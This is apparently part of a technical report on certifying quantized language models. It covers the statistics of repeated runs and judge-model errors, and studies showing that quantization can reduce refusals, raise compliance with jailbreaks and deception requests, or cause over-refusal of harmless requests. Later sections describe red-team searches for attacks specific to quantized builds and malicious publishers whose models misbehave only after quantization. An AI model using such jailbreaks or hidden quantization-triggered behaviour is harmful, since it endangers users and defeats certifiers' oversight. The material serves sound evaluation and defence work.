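Suppose a certifier can afford 5,000 answers from each model. It could ask 1,000 questions five times or 5,000 questions once. Asking more questions is usually better, because the variance of the measured difference in accuracy has two parts:

variance = A / questions + B / (questions × runs)

A measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and B measures the noise from sampling the answers. Singh uses the same breakdown for tests in which a model attempts each question several times.

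If the two models have the same average accuracy and each answers once, A + B equals the flip rate. Suppose that rate is 14%, with A at 0.04 and B at 0.10. The square root of the variance then gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.64 |
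| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 0.35 |

Asking 5,000 questions once gives a more precise result than asking 1,000 questions 100 times, and takes a twentieth of the computing. Extra runs reduce only the sampling noise. If the 1,000 questions happen to suit the quantized model, they will suit it in every run, so more runs cannot bring the error below the square root of A / 1,000, or 0.63 points.

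Dividing the questions into groups does not add information either. Zhuang and colleagues note that five separate groups of 100 questions have the same statistical power as one group of 500. The sample-size formulas for equivalence tests therefore count distinct questions, and a certifier should not count five runs of the same 600 questions as 3,000 questions.

Repeated runs are most useful when a benchmark has few questions and the answers vary a lot, as with reasoning models on AIME. They also show which questions a model answers correctly only some of the time.

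For a recipe, the variance also includes the variance between files divided by the number of files. The GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so this adds an error of 1.5 points if the certifier makes one file and 0.7 points if it makes five. Asking more questions has almost no effect on this error, which on MMLU was much larger than the 0.4-point error from the selection of questions.

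### How much a clean record proves

Some requirements concern failures that should never or almost never happen. Even if a tester sees none in any run, the number of runs limits what this can prove.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that one run is clean is 1 - p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 - p) to the power n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the tester sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p:

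highest plausible failure rate = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

After five runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, a tester would see five clean runs about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
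| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |

After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by n when n is large. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would therefore take about three million such runs. The bound is the worst plausible case, and the true rate may be much lower or zero.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. Running 60 prompts five times each gives 300 answers, but if each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the repeats add nothing. The tester then has 60 independent results, and the bound is 4.9% instead of 1%. Running one prompt 300 times supports a 1% bound for that prompt only.

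The requests that users send also have to resemble the test prompts, which an attacker's requests usually do not.

The same calculation applies to recipes. If a certifier makes five files with different calibration texts and all five pass, up to 45% of the recipe's files could still be faulty. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the recipe's files would pass, the certifier would need to test 59 files and find no failures. Few companies would pay for that with a large model, so certifying each file separately will usually be more practical.

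### Errors that every run repeats

Changing the seed does not reveal a mistake or an arbitrary choice in the test itself. Five runs can agree closely on a wrong score because they all use the same prompt layout and the same scoring rule.

The scoring rule can affect measured accuracy more than quantization does. GSM8K answers contain several lines of working, so the evaluation software has to extract the final number. The standard version has a strict rule for this and a flexible one. When Singh applied both to the same 1,000 answers from the 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one.

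The strict rule looks for a number after four hash signs, but the model often put a dollar sign before the number, so the rule rejected those answers. It rejected 617 of the 1,000 answers, and another scoring program marked more than half of those 617 correct.

Using the same rule for both models does not always solve this problem. If quantization made a model write "$18" where the original wrote "18", its math score would fall under the strict rule even though only the formatting had changed. A certifier can check for this by reading a sample of each model's rejected answers. The choice of judge model can have a similar effect in safety tests.

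Prompt templates are another source of variation. In a pilot study by Zhuang and colleagues, MMLU scores shifted by 2 to 10 points across three layouts that differed in details such as using "Question" or "Q" and placing the options on the same line. This evidence is weak because each layout was tested on only 50 questions, so a 2-point shift amounts to one question and a 10-point shift to five.

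Singh's results are somewhat firmer, although they come from only one small model. He changed one setting at a time on the unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put worked examples in separate chat turns | GSM8K, 200 questions | 57.5% | 51.5% | 24% |
| Turned off the chat template | GSM8K, 200 questions | 57.5% | 47.5% | 32% |
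| Turned off the chat template | MMLU, 400 questions | 41.5% | 46.0% | 21% |

On the same questions, quantizing this model to 4 bits flipped an average of 28.7% of results on GSM8K and 19.9% on MMLU. Changing the template flipped about as many, and it lowered the score on one benchmark while raising it on the other, so a tester could not correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Testers can change these settings without noticing. The evaluation software that Singh used automatically moved the worked examples into separate chat turns whenever he turned on the chat template. If a company tested its quantized model with a newer version of the software than it used for the baseline, it could mistake a change like this for an effect of quantization.

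### Writing a seed requirement

A certifier that wants repeated runs should specify:

- the random choice that each seed controls
- the number of runs and the seeds themselves, chosen before testing
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the maximum answer length, which should match normal use
- the minimum number of different questions
- the hardware, batch size and serving software, and whether the tester should keep them fixed or vary them
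- the prompt template, worked examples and answer-extraction rule, which should be the same for both models
- whether the build has to pass on the average of its runs or in every run
- the publication of per-item outputs from all runs, including any that the tester stopped or repeated

Fixing the seeds in advance prevents a company from rerunning a test with new seeds until its model passes. A model with a 20% chance of passing a single run has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs. Publishing every run makes failures harder to hide.

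For a certificate covering one file, the requirement might read: "Run the certified file and its baseline on all 14,042 MMLU questions, using sampling seeds 1 to 5 and the developer's recommended temperature. Average the five scores for each question, then use the 90% interval for the mean difference across questions to decide whether the file is within 2 points of the baseline." Averaging by question prevents the tester from counting repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence.

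For a recipe, the certifier would also choose the calibration seeds, have the company make a new file with each one, and state whether the average file or a given share of all files must meet the margin. The company should not be allowed to replace a calibration seed that produced a bad file, because users of the recipe could draw a set of texts that works just as badly.

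## Testing refusal, bias and truthfulness directly

A build can pass every accuracy test and still answer harmful requests that its baseline refuses. Testing safety directly takes extra work, so a certifier might hope that a build that still answers ordinary questions well has also kept its safeguards.

### Whether good answers imply safe ones

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar tested this hope on 51 combinations of model and format, six of which served as baselines. The combinations cover six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each at up to seven GGUF precision levels, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

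He measured the quality of a build's answers by their coherence and by how closely they matched reference answers in meaning (BERTScore) and wording (ROUGE-L). The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), truthfulness and social bias.

For all 36 pairs of measures, quality and safety rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is weak evidence because, with so few builds per model, six models would show mixed directions about 97% of the time even if quality and safety were unrelated.

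The individual failures are more telling. Kadadekar counted a build as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this rule, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tenth narrowly missed it:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 |
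| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | -1.46 | -15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | -13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | -0.26 | -12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | -12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | -2.12 | -11.36 |

These changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests he calculated each rate from 220 prompts. If so, even the smallest change is too large to be due to chance.

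The GGUF builds did much better. None at Q4_K_M or above was a hidden danger, and no refusal rate at those levels changed by more than 2.73 points, as scored by the judge model. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after his other checks. He treats Q5_K_M as a cautious minimum for review but would still require safety tests for it.

The count of nine depends on how he measured refusal. He used a search for refusal phrases and the labels of a judge model, gemma3:12b, and for one Mistral-7B build the two measures differed by 65 points. The table appears to use the phrase search. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, so the Llama build at that level would not have met the rule. The largest AWQ and GPTQ changes were still over 50 points by the judge's labels, so the main finding does not depend on the phrase search.

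A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Agreement was lowest on truthfulness, at 73.8%. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds in the table changed category.

The software may also have contributed to the largest drops. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama and used other software for AWQ and GPTQ. It would be strange for rounding to raise quality by 8 points, but both 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B showed this rise. If their baseline ran on different software, a different chat template could explain part of the change. A certifier should run the quantized model and its baseline on the same engine to rule this out.

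Kadadekar also proposes a screening index to decide which builds need a full safety test. It measures changes in how a model words its refusals: how often it uses its most common opening, how many different openings it uses, how evenly it uses them, and how long the refusals are. The index flagged all ten builds in the table and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low risk.

However, he chose the features and cutoffs using these same builds. The index still worked when he left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights, but he found no suitable outside data to test it on. A tester also has to run harmful prompts through the build to calculate the index, which limits how much work it saves.

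These results all come from small models answering single prompts in English. They show that a model can score well on quality even after losing many of its refusals, but not how often this happens in larger models or long conversations.

### What 300 prompts can show

The 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B that complied with more requests to deceive also did worse on ordinary requests. Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 prompts for each test and compared three quantized versions with the 16-bit model:

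| Test | 16-bit rate | Change at 8 bits (points) | Change with AWQ, 4 bits (points) | Change with INT4, 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.67% | +4.33 | +2.66 | +11.00 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 14.67% | -1.34 | -3.67 | +4.33 |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.33% | -3.00 | -5.66 | -1.00 |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.00% | -3.33 | -3.67 | -8.33 |

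They ran each test once and did not report intervals or flip rates. Another study of small models gives a rough flip rate. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 4-bit quantization changed the safety label on about 17% of prompts in the two cases with a clear effect. At that rate, the minimum detectable effect with 300 prompts is 6.7 percentage points.

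The 11-point rise in deception and the 8.3-point fall on ordinary requests are both larger than this. The rise in deception would be statistically significant even if half the answers had flipped. The 4.3-point rise in harmful compliance is a net change of 13 prompts, and would be significant only if fewer than about 38 of the 300 answers had flipped. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take about 700 prompts.

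A larger run by the same researchers makes it more likely that harmful compliance really did rise. On 426 prompts from the same benchmark, compliance rose from 35.92% to 44.13% at INT4. Both rates are much higher than those in the table, which the researchers attribute to using a different judge model for this run.

Kaya's work shows why a second set of prompts is valuable. A later version of Qwen3-4B became much more compliant at 4 bits on 200 development prompts, but on 400 new prompts the rise was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

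Tests of truthfulness need similar care, because a model can identify a true statement and still write a false one when asked. Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, hardly changed at INT4. But Agnihotri and colleagues used a version of the test that compares the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, without having it write its own. To find out whether a build will mislead people, a certifier has to read what it writes.

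### Incoherent answers that count as compliance

Quantization can damage a small model so badly that a safety score no longer measures safety. Qwen3-1.7B's compliance rate on 450 harmful requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56% at INT4. However, a check for repeated three-word sequences marked 42% of the INT4 model's answers as incoherent, compared with 3.11% for the original. When asked for the meanest possible insult, the INT4 model repeated variations on "I'm not insinuating" instead of insulting or refusing.

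The published percentages show how much this could distort the result:

| | 16-bit | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled as compliance | 255 | 349 |
| Incoherent answers | 14 | 189 |
| Coherent answers | 436 | 261 |
| Possible number of coherent, compliant answers | 241 to 255 | 160 to 261 |

The INT4 model gave only 261 coherent answers, so at least 88 of the 349 that the judge labelled as compliance were incoherent. The number of coherent, compliant answers rose by at most 20, or 4.4 percentage points, and may have fallen. Most of the apparent 21-point loss of safety therefore came from counting incoherent answers as compliance. However, the repetition check used to identify incoherent answers is crude, and a repetitive answer can still contain harmful information.

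At INT4, the same model's TruthfulQA score rose by 2.95 points, while the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 41.46% to 9.15%. The model only had to choose between prepared answers on TruthfulQA, so its score there did not show the damage that appeared when it had to write its own.

A certifier should therefore label incoherent answers separately and report the rates of coherent compliance, refusal and incoherence. Leaving incoherent answers out would mean comparing the two models on different prompts.

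### Models that refuse more after quantization

Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. The 16-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 6.2 to 14.0 percentage points. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

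Another of Kaya's tests supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In this test, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original, according to the judge model. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in this test, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the ordinary jailbreak prompts, so a certifier that used only one of the two tests would have missed one of the changes.

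In the test with supplied openings, the 8-bit versions' safety labels differed from the 16-bit model's on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates did not change significantly. The same can happen with accuracy.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as quantization. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size, changed the two models' behaviour by several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the effect. Applying the real errors at half their size made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although a standard measure of how well it predicted text barely changed.

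These results suggest that safety depends on the specific errors in a build, not only on the number of bits. Llama's Q4_K_M version showed no shift, while the standard 4-bit version from another tool did. Kaya's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B also showed no shift, but Kadadekar's AWQ version of the same model refused 23 points less often than its baseline. The two researchers used different conversion tools, prompts and scoring, so each result could be right for its own build. A certifier can't use either result to predict how a third company's AWQ file will behave.

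### Errors by the judge model

Safety tests produce far more text than people can read, so researchers usually have a judge model label it. To check the judge, Kaya labelled 800 answers by hand without knowing which version of the model had written them. For Qwen2.5-3B in the test with supplied openings, the judge labelled 21.1% of answers harmful, while the human labels imply a rate of 38.3%.

Much of the disagreement concerned answers that the 128-token limit had cut off. Many began with a warning, started to comply and then stopped. Human labelers marked such an answer harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver what the user asked for, while the judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

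Such errors make a real change look smaller. If the judge makes the same kinds of error on both models, then:

measured change = (share of harmful answers caught - share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × true change

Of the answers Kaya's judge flagged as harmful, about 89% also had a human label of harmful. Together with the two rates above, this implies the judge detected about 49% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. It would therefore show only about 45% of the true change, so its measured rise of 6.2 points would correspond to a true rise of about 14. Kaya's direct estimate from the human labels is 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

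This affects the choice of margin. With a judge like this one, a measured change of 5 points would mean a true change of about 11, so a build could pass a 5-point limit even though harm had increased by about twice that much.

The formula fails if quantization changes the kinds of errors the judge makes. A quantized model that writes longer answers may have more of them cut off, and one that rambles may confuse the judge. The measured rate could then change even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

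A certifier can check for this with a modest number of human labels. Kaya labelled every pair of answers to which the judge had given different labels, plus a random sample of pairs with matching labels, and weighted the results to represent the full test. The random sample is necessary because the judge can make the same mistake on both answers. Kaya was the only labeller, but a certifier should use several people and report how often they agree.

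### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara tested whether short safety checks miss bias that appears in longer answers. He gave quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B 320 prompts in eight languages. Many were ordinary requests, such as one for advice on scheduling workshops in Lisbon and Havana, that gave the model an opportunity to volunteer a stereotype. He compared the results with short tests of refusal and bias:

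| Test | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound alarming | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Avoids bias in multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Endorses stereotypes, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Endorses stereotypes, according to Qwen3-8B | not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

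The quantized versions passed the short tests, but the independent judge rated about a quarter of their open-ended answers as endorsing stereotypes. Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model, so the original might have endorsed stereotypes just as often.

This undermines Ferrara's conclusion that a compressed model can pass every test and still "reach users measurably more biased". His results do show that short tests can miss bias in longer answers. They could support a certificate that sets an absolute limit on stereotypes, but not a claim that quantization made this model worse.

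The article acknowledges that more compression does not reliably mean more bias, and that the result depends on the judge. It also depends on the benchmark. On another set of prompts, which asked the model to continue biased text, the rate rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits according to the independent judge. With about 960 answers at each level, this rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

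Some of the labels are questionable. One prompt asked for a paragraph of an office party speech praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The 1.1-bit version wrote that those colleagues' dedication, creativity and team spirit had made the year a success. Qwen3-8B labelled this as endorsing a stereotype, and an independent judge gave it at least 2 out of 4 for severity. A certifier that sets a limit on stereotypes should have people check a sample of the flagged answers in each language.

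According to Qwen3-8B, turning on the setting that makes a model reason before it answers roughly halved the rate for Qwen3.6-27B but had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B. A certificate for a model with this setting should therefore state whether it was on during the test.

### Changes for particular groups

An unchanged average can also hide changes in how a model treats particular groups of people. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 sets of questions. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

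On one benchmark, biased answers changed little on average across all the models, falling by 1.1 points for questions about short people and rising by 1.6 points for questions about men. Changes in individual builds ranged from a fall of 14.1 points for short people to a rise of 18.6 points for men.

The detailed results show that the two ends of this range came from different models, although the paper's introduction describes them as occurring within the same one. The fall came from a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B and the rise from a simply rounded version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Opposite changes within one model were smaller. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men.

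The two extreme figures are probably inflated by chance, because they are the largest changes among many groups and builds. A certifier should choose the groups before testing, use enough questions for each one, and correct for the number of comparisons.

The 21% figure comes from free-form conversations that a judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled for harm. On some of the other writing tests, only 40% to 55% of the changes in bias it flagged were real, so Hua and colleagues treat their flip rates for those tests as upper limits. The multiple-choice tests do not have this problem, and on two of them 13% to 14% of answers still flipped.

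Answers were more likely to change when the original model was unsure. On most tests, fewer than 2% of its confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of its most uncertain ones. This is consistent with rounding changing which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. It also suggests that a certifier should include questions on which the original model is unsure, since a test of easy questions may show almost no effect.

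### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model to forget private information, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They usually change the weights very little to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, so quantization can erase the change.

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, 4-bit quantization with a step of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.3, which erases the change. If this happens to most of the changed weights, the forgotten knowledge returns. An 8-bit step is about 16 times smaller, according to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). With a step of 0.00625, the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, which preserves most of the difference.

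*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that unlearning had removed. *DurableUn* (2026) reports tests of seven unlearning methods under simulated 4-bit rounding. The most effective method before quantization was the most fragile afterwards. Accuracy on the knowledge the models were supposed to keep hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

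Later methods try to keep quantization from undoing unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the weight changes in selected layers, making them large enough that more weights cross into a different rounding interval. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weight values that can shift slightly without bringing the knowledge back, and reports that less of it returns with both AWQ and GPTQ.

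Some unlearning methods seem to hold up well under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including in a test of hazardous knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised one measure of memorised news text from 1.1 to 5.8, which was still below the 20.1 scored by a 4-bit model trained without that text.

Researchers tested these methods on models and data they chose, so a certifier can't assume that unlearning will survive in a new build. If a developer claims to have removed knowledge from a model, the certifier should test for that knowledge in the quantized version and compare the result with those from the model before and after unlearning. Comparing the quantized version only with the unlearned 16-bit model would show whether knowledge had returned, but not how much of the original knowledge had.

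### Evidence of little change, and larger models

Several results are reassuring. In the test with supplied openings, the 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals within Kaya's 5-point margin when scored by the judge model. There were too few human labels to confirm this. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in about 2% of overall bias measures at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

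The evidence is mixed on whether larger models tolerate rounding better. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen3.6-27B's refusal rate stayed near 98% even at about one bit per weight, and Gemma-4-31B's was about 96% at both precision levels he reports.

Those high refusal rates come from plainly harmful requests, which a well-trained model refuses with confidence. Kaya's jailbreak prompts, which the original Llama-3.2-3B answered almost half the time, were better suited to detecting a change. A 27-billion-parameter model could refuse plainly harmful requests as reliably as before and still respond differently to difficult ones.

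No public study appears to compare the safety of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters before and after quantization in this much detail. Companies routinely serve models of that size at 4 bits. For those released only in low precision, a certifier would have to set absolute limits on harmful compliance and bias.

### Quantization methods that protect safety

If a quantization method's calibration data contains no harmful requests, the method may not protect the weights that produce refusals. Ferrara makes the same argument about bias. The argument is plausible, but he did not test it by changing the calibration data, and Kaya found shifts in models quantized by simple rounding, which uses no calibration data.

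Researchers have tried to protect safety at different stages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* identifies the weights that matter most to fairness and safety and shields them. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* adds a measure of safe behaviour to the error that the quantization method minimises. It contrasts this with Q-resafe, an earlier method that repairs a model after quantization but needs extra training data and some higher-precision weights.

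Customising a model for a particular task can weaken its safeguards, even if the training examples seem harmless. *Q-realign* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting each layer's quantization settings to restore a pattern in the activations that safe behaviour depends on. The quantized model could therefore be safer than the 16-bit model it came from. The certifier should also compare it with the model before customisation, because matching an unsafe 16-bit model would not show that the quantized model is safe.

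Each of these methods produces a new build with its own rounding errors, so the result needs the same tests as any other build. The certifier should use harmful prompts that the developer did not use to tune the method, since a model can learn to refuse a familiar set of requests without becoming safer in general. The certifier should also test harmless requests, because a method that made the model reject anything resembling a jailbreak would score well on harmful prompts but give worse service to users with legitimate questions.

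## Searching for failures and proving their absence

A fixed set of harmful prompts shows how often a build fails on those prompts, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. Adversarial testers, or red teams, imitate the attacker by using the build's answers to choose the next prompt.

A deliberate search for failures provides different evidence from a benchmark score. Suppose a tester makes 2,000 attempts to cause a failure and 30 succeed. Even one success, if others can reproduce it, refutes a claim that the failure never occurs. But the 1.5% success rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will see the failure, because the tester chose the prompts to cause it. It doesn't predict an attacker's success rate either, since anyone who learns of the 30 successful prompts can reuse them.

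A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The usual bound on the failure rate after a clean record, about 3 divided by the number of runs, doesn't apply because the prompts are not a random sample of the requests that the certificate covers. A search that spreads 1,000 attempts over 50 ideas is much better evidence than one that tries 1,000 variations on a single idea.

Researchers can measure how many failures a search misses when a network is small enough for a mathematical method to find them all. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) did this with a network that reads handwritten digits, testing whether tiny changes to each of 244 images could make the network misread it. The paper's percentages imply that an automated search missed three of 74 vulnerable images at 6 bits, four of 33 at 7 bits and none of 21 at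 10 bits. Although the search was designed for quantized networks, it was less reliable at low precision.

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's failures to check testers' findings against. A certifier could instead give the testers a second build with ten known weaknesses, without telling them what the weaknesses are. If they find only two, then finding nothing in the build under test is weak evidence that it has no weaknesses.

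### What a test report has to state

"Our red team found no serious problems" is not enough for a certifier to judge the search. The report should identify the exact build and also state:

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they want and what counts as success | A build may resist casual users but not experts |
| Access | Whether testers had only the answers or also the weights, and which settings they could change | Anyone can study the weights of an open model, so a test through a chat window may be too easy |
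| Effort | Testers' skills, hours, number of attempts and computing power | A two-hour search says little about an attacker with a month |
| Stopping rule | When the search would end, as decided beforehand | A company could otherwise stop while the results still look good |
| Scoring | The rule or judge model for labelling answers, and how well it agrees with people | Different rules can give very different results |
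| Held-out prompts | Results on requests that the testers did not use to develop the attack | A weakness may be specific to a few requests |

A useful statement might read: "Four security specialists spent 200 hours attacking this build, a limit set in advance regardless of what they found. They had the weights and could change the system prompt. They found no way to obtain working instructions for the tasks on our list." This supports a claim about attackers with similar skills and resources, but not a claim that no such attack exists.

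The testers can give the prompts that cause failures to the developer and the certifier instead of publishing them, so both can reproduce the failures without helping attackers.

### One search, two verdicts

The choice of scoring rule greatly affected the outcome when Agnihotri and colleagues searched for an attack that would work on the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B but not on the 16-bit one. They scored the results in two ways. A judge model decided whether an answer really fulfilled the harmful request, while phrase matching counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. On 426 held-out prompts, the compliance rates were:

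| Scoring | Model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 16-bit | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| Judge model | 4-bit | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| Phrase matching | 16-bit | 38.3% | 44.6% |
| Phrase matching | 4-bit | 46.2% | 80.1% |

The gap between the models grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points according to the judge, and from 8.0 to 35.5 according to phrase matching. Many of the 4-bit model's answers sounded cooperative but contained little harmful content, so phrase matching made it look as if the model had lost most of its safeguards.

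The judge's labels show a much smaller effect. The 4-bit model complied with nine more prompts than before. Most of the wider gap came from the 16-bit model, which complied with 14 fewer. A certifier concerned about absolute harm would care mainly about the increase of nine. People should still check a sample of the answers, especially where the two scoring methods disagree.

The held-out prompts also mattered because, according to the judge, the gap widened by 29 points on the 24 prompts that the researchers used to develop the attack, but by only 5.4 points on the others. Even the 5.4 points could be partly due to chance. If the attack changed 17% of each model's labels, the rate that Kaya found for some 4-bit models, the standard error would be about 2.8 points and the result would fall just short of significance.

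The researchers acknowledge that they did not look for attacks that work only on the 16-bit model. Their experiment therefore shows that a quantized model can have weaknesses of its own, but not that it is more vulnerable overall. To compare two builds fairly, testers should search both for weaknesses with equal effort.

### Searching the quantized build itself

A search on the 16-bit model can miss weaknesses that appear only after quantization, and it can find attacks that no longer work on the quantized model. In an experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues, about 20 images were vulnerable both before quantization and at 10 bits. For about four of them, the specific changes that fooled the original network did not fool the 10-bit version.

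Trying known attacks on the quantized build is still an easy way to start. But if they all fail, testers have shown only that those attacks don't work. They also need to choose new inputs based on the quantized build's outputs, using the serving software and settings listed in the certificate.

### Honest, unknown and malicious publishers

Most differences between a model and its quantized version are accidental, but a publisher can also prepare a model that looks benign at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it. The value of each check depends on who made the file:

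| Check | Honest developer | Unknown third party | Malicious publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build record and hashes | Identify the tested build | Let the certifier repeat the conversion | Identify the file but don't make it safe |
| Accuracy and safety tests | Find accidental damage | Find damage from a poor conversion | May find nothing if the publisher prepared for them |
| New conversion from the original weights | Rarely necessary | Avoids relying on the third party's file | May reproduce the harmful behaviour |
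| Adversarial search on the quantized build | Finds weaknesses the developer didn't know about | Finds weaknesses in the converted file | Offers the best chance of finding hidden behaviour |

An honest developer can supply the original weights, the calibration texts and the results of earlier tests. The certifier still has to check the developer's conclusions, since honest people can overlook a weakness or choose a lenient scoring rule.

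When an unknown third party has quantized a model, the certifier can often avoid having to decide whether to trust that party. If a reputable developer published the original weights, the certifier can quantize them and certify its own version instead. If users need the third party's file, the certifier can use the build record to repeat the conversion.

A malicious publisher is the hardest case because the original weights may already contain the problem and still do very well on 16-bit tests. Comparing the quantized file with a clean build at the same precision would help, but the certifier may have no clean version of the publisher's model. The certifier should test every quantized build separately with prompts the publisher hasn't seen, and investigate large changes from the 16-bit version. If it has strong reasons to distrust the publisher, it may have to refuse certification, because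 even a long search could miss hidden behaviour.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical argument to cover every input in a defined set without testing each one. Changing each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit by at most one shade of grey can give about 10^374 different images. No computer could test them all, but a proof can show that a network classifies every one as the same digit. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, define this property, local robustness, as the absence of any input within a given distance of the original that changes the network's answer.

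The earlier example with two competing words is simple enough to verify by hand. For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the original model scored word B at 0.78 and word A at 0.77. Subtracting A's weights from B's gives a formula for B's lead:

lead = -0.07 × first input + 0.24 × second input - 0.40 × third input

At inputs 1, 2 and 1, B's lead is 0.01. If each input can change by up to 0.01, the lead can fall by at most 0.01 × (0.07 + 0.24 + 0.40), or 0.0071. The lead stays above zero, which proves that the original model picks B for every combination of inputs in this region.

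The rounded weights give a different formula:

lead = -0.1 × first input + 0.2 × second input - 0.4 × third input

After quantization, B's lead over A at the same point is -0.1, and the allowed changes can raise it by at most 0.007. The quantized model therefore picks A throughout the region where the original provably picks B.

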